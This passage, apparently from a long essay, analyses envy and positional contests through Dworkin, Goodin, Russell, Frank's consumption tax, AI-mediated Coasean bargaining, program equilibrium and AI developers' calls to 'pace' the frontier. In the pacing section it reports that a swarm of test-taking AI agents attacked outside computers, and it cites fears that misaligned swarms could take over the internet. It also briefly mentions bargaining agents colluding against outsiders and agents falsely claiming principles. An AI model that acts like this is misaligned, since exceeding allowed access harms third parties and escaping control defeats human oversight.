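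Dworkin's other argument concerns people whose preferences come from a political theory. A Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so Dworkin thinks it cannot be neutral towards a theory that denies this. Chang finds no strict contradiction, because a utilitarian can believe that a theory is false, argue against it, and still count the disappointment of those who hold it. But this utilitarian's decisions would then depend partly on which theories are popular, and he would sacrifice some people's personal interests to theories he rejects.

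Dworkin's argument also excludes both too much and too little. It would exclude preferences based on John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice, because that theory is also a rival to utilitarianism, but it would not exclude the preferences of a man who has no theory but sympathises more readily with people of his own race. Dworkin needs his broader rule against external preferences to exclude those.

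Personal and external preferences are hardest to separate when the good is positional. BLTC Research's *Preference* defines a personal preference as one about what I do or get, and an external preference as one about what other people do or get. A wish to own the largest house in the street is about both. Chang notes that Dworkin never specified what counts as a good, and that a broad enough definition would make every external preference personal. If rank is a good, for example, a proud person's wish to outrank others is a personal preference. Chang suggests that Dworkin may have meant only a person's own sensory or physical experiences, in which case the machine would count the extra rooms but not the pleasure of having more of them than the neighbours.

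### Goodin's attempt to launder by consent

Most liberal societies deal with vicious preferences through rights, which rule out certain options however much they would satisfy people's preferences overall. Goodin called such rights output filters and proposed input filters instead, which keep the vicious preferences out of the calculation. With rights alone, malice can still influence the choice among the remaining options. Goodin also thought that a government disrespects a person by counting other people's wish to degrade them, even if it does nothing further.

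Goodin looked within people's own preferences for reasons to launder them, so that the machine or official would not have to impose an outside moral view. The clearest case is an envious man who wishes he weren't envious, since ignoring his envy gives him something he wants. A sadist has no such wish, but Goodin argued that he enjoys humiliating people only because society recognises a dignity in them that it doesn't recognise in dogs, so he needs public policy to respect that dignity. The argument is ingenious but not very convincing, because a sadist could want policy to respect people's dignity and still want an exception for himself.

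Goodin also proposed mutual forbearance, in which each person gives up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same. He suggested that people might agree to rule out the pursuit of status goods in this way once they saw that it defeats itself. But the bargain is easiest to reach when it makes the least difference. Two equally envious people might well agree to it, but their envy cancels out in a plain sum anyway. If Alice is envious and Bob is contented, her envy gives her extra weight, so she has no reason to give it up. Goodin would accept a hypothetical agreement, so he could ask what Alice would have chosen before she knew which of them was envious. The machine would then be overruling Alice's actual preferences on the basis of hypothetical ones.

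There is some evidence that people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Goodin cites anthropologists who compared how Thai villagers said they would vote on public works with how they voted at the village meeting. The two often differed, and concern for the community became more important as the discussion went on. A machine that learned only from private behaviour would miss this change.

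### Russell's cautious thumb on the scales

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses the term "negative altruism" for wanting another person to be worse off, even when this leaves one's own intrinsic well-being unchanged. He distinguishes it from ordinary greed, in which a person takes a larger share and is merely content for someone else to have less. After quoting Harsanyi's argument about goodwill, Russell says it seems reasonable in this case for designers to put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice".

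He says that negative altruism is far more common than one might expect, and comes less from sadism than from envy, resentment and pride. The economist Jeffrey Sachs once told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. One anecdote can't show how common such feelings are. Experiments that let people pay to lower others' incomes are better evidence.

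Russell is much less definite about envy and pride. He says that "we might propose" giving them little or no weight, but adds that they may be hard to separate from caring and may be essential to self-esteem. Because they are so widespread, he wants people to think very carefully about the effects of ignoring them. He leaves the question open, but hopes that people who deal every day with purely altruistic machines may become less proud and envious.

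Russell is blunter in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from 2019, where one line reads "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". The slide groups pride and envy with sadism, gives them all zero weight, and mentions none of the difficulties. Anyone who cites Russell for the view that machines should simply ignore envy is relying on this slide. The book, published the same year, is a better guide to what he thinks because it gives his reasons.

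### Telling envy from a lack of caring

Russell says it is hard to distinguish an Alice who cares a lot about Bob but suffers from envy from one who cares only a little and has no envy. If his formula is taken literally, it is impossible. Suppose Alice's caring is 0.5, her envy is 0.5 and she has no pride. Her utility is then:

U_A = (1 + 0.5)w_A + (0.5 − 0.5)w_B = 1.5w_A

A completely selfish Alice has a utility of w_A. This differs from the first Alice's utility only in scale, so the two Alices would behave identically for their whole lives. But removing envy changes the first Alice's utility to w_A + 0.5w_B, while the second's is still w_A.

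More generally, Alice's choices reveal only how much weight she puts on Bob's well-being relative to her own. If C is her caring and k is the sum of her envy and pride, that ratio is (C − k)/(1 + k), and many combinations of C and k give the same value.

| Alice | C | k | Weight on Bob that her choices reveal | Weight on Bob after laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caring and envious | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
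| Slightly envious | 0 | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Caring and very envious | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The machine's decision depends on whether Alice is selfish or both caring and envious. Suppose it can give either 12 units of well-being to Alice or 10 to Bob, and Bob has no feelings about Alice. If Alice is selfish, the laundered total is 12 for giving to her and 10 for giving to Bob, so she gets the benefit. If she is caring and envious, her caring adds 5 to Bob's 10, so the totals are 12 and 15. Bob then gets the benefit, although Alice has never done anything that a selfish person wouldn't do.

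More realistic assumptions about envy would help a machine distinguish it from caring. The formula treats a gap in well-being the same way whether Alice is ahead or behind. If she feels envy when she is behind but no pride when she is ahead, she will act selfishly until she overtakes Bob and then start to help him. A machine that saw her in both positions could separate the two motives. People also mostly envy what they can see, so an Alice who nurses Bob through an illness but resents his new car is probably both caring and envious. In each case, though, the machine must already know something about how envy works, which it can't learn from Alice's choices alone.

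Dworkin's rule avoids the problem by excluding caring about others as well. The machine then treats every Alice in the table as putting no weight on Bob's well-being, and adds up each person's intrinsic well-being. It must still measure that well-being separately from people's feelings about others, and Russell acknowledges considerable dispute about whether the two can be neatly separated.

### Self-respect, injustice and affection

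Russell's worry about self-esteem draws on social identity theory, which holds that people's self-esteem depends on their standing within a group and the group's standing among others. If that is right, a machine that gave no weight to pride might do serious harm. A defender of laundering can answer that losing self-respect makes a person's life go worse, so the machine should count it as lost well-being. It could then protect Bob from humiliation without counting Alice's pleasure in outranking him. This answer works for people who can respect themselves as equals, but if someone's self-respect requires being above others, their intrinsic well-being includes the comparison it was supposed to exclude.

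Resentment raises a different problem, because it may express a complaint about injustice. In Russell's example, a generous Bob accepts having less than Alice. Russell says that a Bob who minded would need a different model, with a term for resentment over differences in well-being, but the formula's envy term already measures this. A machine that set the envy term to zero would ignore a complaint that many people would think fair.

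Harsanyi could reply that an injustice counts whether or not anyone resents it, because the victim is worse off. Russell similarly says that society can punish wrongdoers for deterrence and prevention, weighing the harm to them against the benefit to everyone else, without counting anyone's wish to see them suffer. These replies work when the injustice lowers the victim's well-being, but a plain sum of well-being doesn't depend on who has more, so it leaves out complaints about unequal shares. If the machine counts people's dislike of inequality, as Russell would allow, it must find out whether Bob objects to inequality or only to Alice's being ahead. It could perhaps check whether he minds a similar gap between two strangers, or one in his own favour.

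Someone must also decide which preferences are antisocial. Harsanyi had no formal test and said that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward. Chang discusses a narrower filter that would remove only preferences based on the belief that some people are worth less than others. It would miss the preferences of someone who thinks certain jobs are morally wrong for women but does not think women are worth less than men. In Russell's version, the machines' designers would influence which preferences count, although he doesn't want AI researchers to decide what people ought to want.

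Counting every preference doesn't avoid this responsibility, since whoever sets the scale for comparing people's utilities also decides how much people gain from envy. Goodin expected public officials to launder preferences and voters to hold those officials to account afterwards, but a private developer doesn't face that check.

Finally, excluding malice because it is an external preference means excluding affection too. Russell imagines that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. A machine that ignored Bob's love for her might divide things evenly between them, even though he would much rather she had more. Harsanyi can count Bob's love because he objects to ill will, not to external preferences in general. But he must then also count the preferences of the popular student's thirty friends. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people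 do. He bears no malice, but counting his sympathies would still favour white applicants.

As a compromise, the machine could ignore people's affection for others when it divides things up, but let them give away their shares. Chang defends rights that people can give up in this way. Bob could then pass his share to his daughter, though the affection of someone with nothing to give would not help anyone.

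### Contests without envy

Even perfect laundering would remove only part of the waste in a contest. The envious Alice would give up 13.3 units to take 10 from Bob. A personal assistant that ignored her envy would give up at most 10 on her behalf. That would save the 3.3 she would have given up out of spite, but she could still lose almost as much in taking the 10 units as she gained. Her motive would then be ordinary greed, which Russell excludes from negative altruism.

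The two students competing for a university place don't need to be greedy, and Harsanyi's argument gives a machine no reason to refuse them help. His full sentence denies any duty to help one person hurt another "out of sheer sadism, ill will, or malice", so it applies only to a student who wants her rival to suffer. The quotation in *Human Compatible* stops just before those words, and without them the principle might seem to excuse a machine from helping any student win, because the loser is hurt.

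Dworkin's test also keeps the students' preferences. It even keeps the preference of the white applicant who supports segregation only because it leaves him fewer rivals. Laundering would remove any pleasure one student took in shutting the other out, but it wouldn't change what coaching is worth to them, so both would still buy it.

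## The view that the rules of the contest should change, not the preferences

A third view is that the rules of the contest should change while people's preferences stay the same. If competing cost more, or if rivals could rely on each other's promises, they would waste less even with the same preferences. Some supporters want a public authority to set common rules, such as a tax or a cap. Others expect AI systems acting for the competitors to strike bargains that people find too slow or too expensive to arrange themselves.

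### Frank's case for a tax

The economist Robert Frank has made the best-known case for common rules. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that people care more about their relative position for some goods than for others, so they spend too much on those goods and too little on the rest. In an example from a critical review in Mises Daily, neighbours who try to outdo one another with larger houses all give up leisure and end up no further ahead.

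Suppose Alice and Bob each have 100 to divide between visible goods, v, such as a house, and unseen goods, n, such as insurance. Each has the utility

ln n + ln v + (ln v − ln v′)

where v′ is the other person's visible spending. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before. The first two terms measure what the goods are worth in themselves, and the bracket measures the pleasure of being ahead or the pain of being behind.

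Alice can't change what Bob spends, so she maximizes ln n + 2 ln v. An extra unit of visible goods raises her utility by 2/v, and giving up a unit of unseen goods to pay for it lowers it by 1/n. These are equal when v is twice n, so she spends 66.7 on visible goods and 33.3 on unseen ones. Bob does the same. Neither is ahead, so the brackets are zero and each ends with ln 33.3 + ln 66.7, or about 7.71. If both had spent 50 on visible goods, each would have had 7.82.

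| Utility of Alice and Bob | Bob spends 50 on visible goods | Bob spends 66.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice spends 50 on visible goods | 7.82 and 7.82 | 7.54 and 7.99 |
| Alice spends 66.7 | 7.99 and 7.54 | 7.71 and 7.71 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The loss looks small when measured in utility, but Alice and Bob would each need about 106 while competing to do as well as they could on 100 without competing.

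Now suppose the government puts a 100% tax on visible goods, which doubles their price, and returns the revenue in equal shares. If the rebate is 50, each person has 150 to spend. The tax doesn't change how much they care about visible goods, so they still spend two-thirds of their money, or 100, on them. Half of that is tax, so each gets 50 worth of visible goods and has 50 left for unseen ones. The government has collected 50 from each person, which covers the rebates. Both end with 7.82.

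The right tax rate is 100% because, when both spend 50, one more unit of visible goods for Alice reduces Bob's satisfaction as much as losing one unit of his unseen goods would. Economists call a tax that matches the harm to others Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou. The calculation assumes that people treat the rebate as fixed, which is reasonable in a country of millions. With only two taxpayers, half of Alice's tax would come back to her, so at a 100% rate she would spend 57.1 on visible goods. The rate would have to be 200% to bring her down to 50.

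If people are equally envious, their envy cancels out in the total, so a government could want this tax whether or not it thought envy deserved any weight. But suppose only Alice cares about rank. She then loses by comparison whatever Bob gains from a visible good. A government that counted her feelings in full would see no net benefit in his owning anything visible, while one that ignored them would leave him his 50. Changing the rules therefore avoids the question of which preferences should count, but only when people are fairly alike.

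### From the example to a tax code

Frank proposes a progressive consumption tax, which he defends in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008). It would spare the tax office the impossible task of listing every good that people buy to impress. According to an article published by FEPS, a European think tank, families would report their income and savings and pay tax on the difference at steeply rising rates, in place of the present income tax. The article uses weddings as an example. Couples want a special occasion, but "special" is relative, and growing inequality has raised the standard. The article adds that expensive weddings appear to make divorce more likely. This causal claim is doubtful, since couples who spend a lot may differ in other ways, but the case for the tax doesn't depend on it.

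An article in Cornell Alumni Magazine predicts that if the rich spent less, the people just below them would too, and so on down the scale, and that this would be worth several trillion dollars a year in the United States. The article also argues that a tax phased in at full employment need not cause a recession, because output depends on total spending and the tax would mainly shift money from consumption to investment. Frank (2025) connects changes in tax policy with public investment in care, which voters resist because they expect to lose more from higher taxes than they gain. If his theory is right, they overestimate the loss, because nobody falls behind relative to others when everyone cuts back together.

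The size of the gain depends on how strongly people care about rank, and critics dispute Frank's evidence on that. A tax on all consumption also favours saving over spending but doesn't favour unseen goods over visible ones, so it reduces waste only if people compete less over what they save than over what they spend. *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2023) models people who compare both consumption and wealth, partly with people in other countries, and works out when such comparisons cause no inefficiency.

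A change to the example shows how that can happen. Suppose Alice and Bob compare their unseen goods as keenly as their visible ones. The two temptations then balance, and each person spends 50 on visible goods without any tax. A 100% tax on visible goods would cut that spending to 33.3 and lower both people's utility from 7.82 to 7.71, the same loss the tax was meant to prevent.

McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, object that the tax would have downsides that Frank overlooks. They draw on Joseph Schumpeter's view that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities over time. For example, the first mobile phones were status symbols, and the people who overpaid for them helped to finance the cheap ones. A defender of the tax can reply that it would also free up money for investment, some of which would go into new products.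 The objection is stronger for new kinds of goods than for spending such as larger weddings, which has no obvious benefit for anyone else.

### Limits on effort

A cap restricts the effort directly. If two lawyers competing for one partnership each try to stay later than the other, a limit on working hours means both go home earlier and their chances stay the same. A limit on campaign spending works the same way for two candidates whose advertisements mostly cancel out. Frank's 2008 paper compares such contests with military arms races, where treaties that limit weapons act as caps.

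Either a levy or a ban would stop both students from buying coaching. Buying it gains each student 20, so a levy of 21 on each course would deter them both, and nobody would ever pay it. But if each course also taught a student something worth 30 to her, both would still buy it under the levy, while a ban would deprive them of useful lessons.

Both kinds of rule are bound to reduce some useful effort, because the same hour of work can serve a client and outdo a colleague. Campaign advertisements also inform voters, and a low spending limit may favour the incumbent, whose name people already know. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down limits on candidates' own campaign spending because it regarded them as limits on speech. People also tend to shift their effort to whatever the rule doesn't cover. If a university could stop its applicants from buying coaching, some would pay for impressive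 internships instead.

### Rules for AI systems

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to other people. It is socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account everyone it affects. By these definitions, an assistant that recommends coaching is directly aligned but not socially aligned. In one of the paper's examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, finds that it is making politics more polarised, and carries on. His system is directly aligned, because it does what he wanted, but it is not socially aligned.

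Because people disagree about so much, Korinek and Balwit ask only that a system respect the rankings people generally agree on. This makes their standard practical but rather undemanding. They describe two corporations whose AI systems take customers from each other. Society allows such competition if it benefits consumers and stays within the law, so each system is socially aligned even though it greatly harms its rival. The students' assistants would also pass, because coaching is legal and few people object to it. The waste would continue until enough people agreed on a norm against it.

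AI may make norms easier to enforce once they exist. Korinek and Balwit recommend imposing some norms directly on AI systems as well as on their operators. Regulators found it hard to tell whether individual loan officers were biased, for example, but they can test a lending algorithm. Inspecting a few popular tutoring products would also be easier than inspecting millions of households, although families could still hire a human tutor. National rules would not settle contests between countries, and Korinek and Balwit expect less agreement in larger groups.

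Private companies make rules too. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect platforms to charge for actions that AI makes almost free, such as posting or sending messages in bulk. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI systems for reading their pages. Shahidi and colleagues see this as an application of Pigou's reasoning, since the visitor pays for the burden it imposes. But a company protecting its own profits may set the charge too high or exempt its own products.

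Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would build the norms into the assistant's role. They argue that a good assistant promotes its user's interests within limits that protect other people, much as a self-driving car takes its passenger home but obeys the rules of the road. Where people haven't agreed on the limits, the assistant could follow the norms they would agree on if they bargained, so that they don't have to hold the negotiations. Two equally able students would agree to do without coaching, but a rich student competing with a poor one might refuse, because coaching gives her an advantage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the bargain should start from a fair position, or that the terms should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. That would justify overruling the rich student, but someone would first have to decide which position is fair.

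Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider what happens if people can't agree. When an AI system barely affects anyone else, disagreement does little harm, because each person can use their own system. When systems make others much worse off, as they do in positional contests, the result may be a prisoner's dilemma, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can only hope that people will negotiate at least minimal standards.

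*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the institutions around an AI system must change along with it. In its example, political pressure makes schools concentrate on standardised test scores, so nobody debates the shared aim of educating creative or well-rounded people. An assistant that serves a family in such a system will help the child score higher. If the school selected pupils in some other way, the assistant's task would change, but families would still compete for scarce places. The paper also suggests higher taxes on activity that harms human well-being or, like zero-sum financial speculation, is detached from it.

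To identify such activity, regulators would need a better record of what people care about than choices or slogans provide. Edelman and colleagues propose structured descriptions of values and the reasons behind them, but acknowledge that the work is still mostly theoretical. Their most encouraging evidence is an experiment in which a language model interviewed people about difficult questions, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion. The participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its outcome were fair, even if their own value had not won. But none of them stood to lose a job or a university place because of the result, as competitors would.

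### Coase and the bargaining machine

The alternative to a common rule is a deal between the people concerned. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, people will settle such conflicts efficiently. Suppose driving down a certain street saves a delivery firm $8, and the fumes do $5 worth of harm to the residents. If the residents have a right to clean air, the firm can pay them between $5 and $8 to let it drive through. If the firm has a right to use the street, it drives through without paying, because the residents won't pay the $8 it would need to stay away. If the fumes do $12 worth of harm, the truck goes another way in both cases, either because the firm won't pay what the residents would accept or because they pay it to stay away. The truck takes the same route whoever holds the right,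 but the right determines who pays.

Bargains like this are rare because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, thinks AI agents could remove most of that difficulty. (He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) Each person would have an agent. If a child in the house had asthma, the agent would quote a price to any diesel truck seeking to use the street, and the truck's agent would pay or choose another route. A woman in labour could pass for free, because the neighbours want her to get to hospital quickly. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name a single price.

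Others share this hope. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents that negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks near-term AI could help groups find deals that benefit all of them. Shahidi and colleagues are more guarded. They expect agents to make searching, negotiating and contracting much easier, but leave open whether people will be better off overall, partly because employers could receive more applications than they can handle once applying takes little effort.

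In the students' case, each could promise to pay the other 25 if she bought coaching. Buying it would then leave a student 5 worse off, whatever her rival did, so both would keep the agreement. Two students could arrange this themselves, but only agents could make it practical for thousands of applicants. The agreement also requires a court that will enforce the payment and a way to find out who bought coaching.

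### Promises that machines can keep

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, sets out a research programme for machines that help people and other machines to cooperate. Commitment is one of its main subjects. A program might be able to prove in advance what it will do, so the other side would not have to rely on a promise that a person could later break.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had shown how this could work in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both students submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, don't buy coaching. Otherwise, buy it." The programs match, so neither student buys coaching and each can expect 50. If one student submits a different program, her rival's program buys coaching and she can expect at most 20, so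 she has no reason to switch. She also takes no risk by submitting the matching program, because it buys coaching if her rival's program is different.

Reading the code thus turns a one-off prisoner's dilemma into a game in which cooperation is stable, without a court or a change in anyone's preferences. But it doesn't guarantee cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure alone, including the one in which both buy coaching. Requiring an exact match is also fragile, since one extra space in a program would make both sides compete. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a more robust program, which cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise simulates its rival and copies its move.

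The harder problem is making sure that the program controls what the student actually does. A student could submit the cooperative program and then visit a tutor herself. Companies are also reluctant to show rivals their code, and it is hard to predict what a large neural network will do by reading its code. Edelman and colleagues therefore suggest that agents built on language models could make commitments about the values they will follow, but they leave open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles. A mediator might be more practical, because neither student would have to read the other's program, though both would have to trust the mediator. If both students handed their decisions to it, it would buy no coaching, and if only one did, it would buy coaching for her.

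In a 2021 paper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to agents' instructions that leave every principal at least as well off, however the agents would have played. They considered a case in which principals can't predict how their agents will behave. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 and each can be tough or yield. If both yield, each side gets 50. If only one is tough, its side gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both are tough, they go to court, where each side has an even chance of winning the 100 but pays 30 in fees, so each can expect 20. It's hard to predict what two capable agents would do, because being tough is better only if the other side yields.

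The principals could agree that if both agents are tough, a coin toss will replace the court case. Each side could then expect 50 from a clash instead of 20. But the agents must keep bargaining as if a clash would still incur the legal fees. Otherwise both would always be tough, because a clash would no longer deter them, and a principal whose agent would have won 60 would get only 50. If the agents behave as before, every other outcome stays the same and a clash becomes less costly, so neither principal can lose by signing. The agreement requires each agent to act reliably on stakes it knows to be false, and building such an agent is harder than specifying it.

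### Hold-outs and threats

Even when bargaining is easy, people can lie about what they would accept. Krier discusses a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, so any one of them could demand an absurd price. He proposes a club in which each owner privately states a minimum and everyone receives the same price if the deal goes through. Exaggerating is supposed to be pointless, because it can prevent the deal and doesn't raise the owner's payment.

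This isn't quite right if everyone must agree. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the building is worth 100 to the developer. If all three get the same price, it has to be at least 30, so the developer pays 90. The third owner can raise the price to 33 by claiming that is her minimum, and the deal still goes through at 99. If she misjudges the developer and claims 34, the total comes to 102 and the deal fails, though it would have produced a gain of 40. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the difficulty is general. When a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Faster negotiators don't help, because each side still has an interest in hiding what it would accept.

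Krier proposes two further remedies for hold-outs. Owners would pay a regular tax on the value they claim, so a person who priced a house at $10 million to block a building would be taxed on $10 million. A coalition that vetoed a project would have to compensate everyone who lost out because of it. Both might well work, but no hold-out would volunteer for either, so they would have to be public rules.

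Threats are worse than hold-outs, because people can create them for profit. Suppose the two students have agreed to do without coaching, and a third, equally able person, who doesn't want the place, announces that she will apply. Each student's chance would fall from a half to a third, so each would pay up to 16.7 to keep her out, and she could collect as much as 33.3 from the two of them. The more easily agents can find and pay one another, the more such threats there will be. An agent could refuse on principle to pay, but it would have to tell a false threat from a sincere wish to apply, because a sincere applicant has every right to bargain.

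Krier accepts that some threats, such as a plan to release a pathogen, must not be open to bargaining in any market. He leaves these cases to the state, along with the enforcement of contracts. The law would also have to decide which lesser threats count as extortion.

### Weak parties and absent ones

A bargain starts from what each side can get without it, so it tends to preserve the advantages people already have. Suppose only one of the students can afford coaching. Without a deal, she ends up with 70 and the other student with nothing. She would therefore refuse an even draw but accept one that gave her at least a 70% chance. If they skip the coaching and split the saving of 30 equally, the rich student gets an 85% chance and the poor one 15%, which leaves both better off. A ban on coaching would have saved the same amount and given each student a 50% chance.

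A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute website, which published Krier's essay, warns that a world with contracts for everything may favour the rich because they will have better agents. Krier expects good agents to become cheap, as good phones have, and suggests vouchers for people who can't afford one. Shahidi and colleagues agree that software costs almost nothing to copy, but note that results may also depend on how much computing power an agent uses. If so, families could spend more and more on computing to out-negotiate one another, although the returns would probably diminish.

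An agent may also serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers without its user knowing. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls these parties "shadow principals". For example, a free assistant provided by a coaching company probably would not negotiate an end to coaching on a student's behalf.

People outside the bargain can lose even when everyone inside it gains. Two trainee surgeons competing for the same post might save themselves effort but harm their patients if they agreed to study less. If the agents of two rival shops agree to stop undercutting each other, customers pay more, which is why competition law forbids such deals between people. Jurcys and Fenwick propose in *Copyright and Agentic Governance* that agents negotiate over the use of creative work, and they list collusion among the failures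 they expect, along with conflict and miscoordination. Krier suggests including the people left out, since their agents could easily represent them. This works for shoppers and perhaps for patients, but people who don't yet exist would need someone to appoint an agent for them.

Even among people who are present, someone must decide who holds which rights at the start, and Krier treats this as a constitutional choice. He acknowledges that a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute only because he needs the cash. He also acknowledges that the first allocation tends to last, because people ask far more for a right they own than they would pay to acquire it. He would begin with the rights courts have already established and leave changes to democratic politics. Those rights include the right to buy coaching, so the rich student would keep her advantage in the bargain until voters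 took it away.

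## The view that AI developers must slow down together

AI developers often say they are caught in the same kind of contest as the two students. They say each would prefer a slower and safer pace, but any developer that slowed down alone would fall behind while its rivals went on taking the same risks. On this view, developers have to slow down together. Supporters use the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

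### What the developers ask for

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces most of it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers warned that automating AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone could understand or control them, so society might need a way to buy time. But they wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they left open when the tools should be used.

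SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the letter's first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by early August. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists among the signers OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and three co-founders of its rival Anthropic. OpenAI also backed the letter as a company, saying in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

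Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the letter, and in September he wanted to start at once. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test attacked outside computers, including those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

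He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the faults that worry him, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
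2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, but that step slows it only a little. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does not want US companies to slow down while Chinese companies are free to continue. He would first seek narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and perhaps later a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

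Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. The endorsements were fairly thin. Altman promised to match only the first step, and Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Lawmakers responsible for three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to work together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

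Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The developers' own statements fit the assurance game better. A developer that really prefers a shared slowdown needs only a reason to trust its rivals, and evaluators inside every company could provide one. But some developers may prefer to race no matter what the others do. Amodei allows for this when he says, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, that regulation would work best because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

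### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the argument its best-known mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five parts:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, m.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1.
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
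4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster that ruins everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 2 and 1.6, both know these figures, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team takes every precaution, it scores 1. The weaker team can then win by setting its safety just below 0.6, which gives it almost a 60% chance of a safe victory instead of nothing. To keep the weaker team from profiting by undercutting it, the stronger team has to lower its own safety to 0.4, where the weaker team couldn't win even with no precautions. The stronger team wins, but the chance of disaster is 60%.

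If enmity is 0.5, the weaker team has more to lose from a disaster, because its rival's safe victory is worth half as much to it as its own. The stronger team can now keep its safety at 0.8. To win, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, and even a 40% chance of its own safe victory is worth no more to it than an 80% chance of its rival's. The chance of disaster falls to 20%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

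Both teams would gain from an agreement to take full precautions. The stronger team would still win and could expect 1 instead of 0.8, while the weaker team could expect 0.5 instead of 0.4. But the weaker team would be tempted to break the agreement, since it could get almost 0.6 by secretly cutting its safety to just below 0.6. The stronger team would not be tempted, because it wins anyway. Any inspection would therefore have to focus on the weaker team.

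### Teams, enmity and information

Armstrong and his co-authors also consider teams that know less. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level, m/(ne), where n is the number of teams. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + (n − 1)e). In both cases safety can't exceed 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when m is 3.

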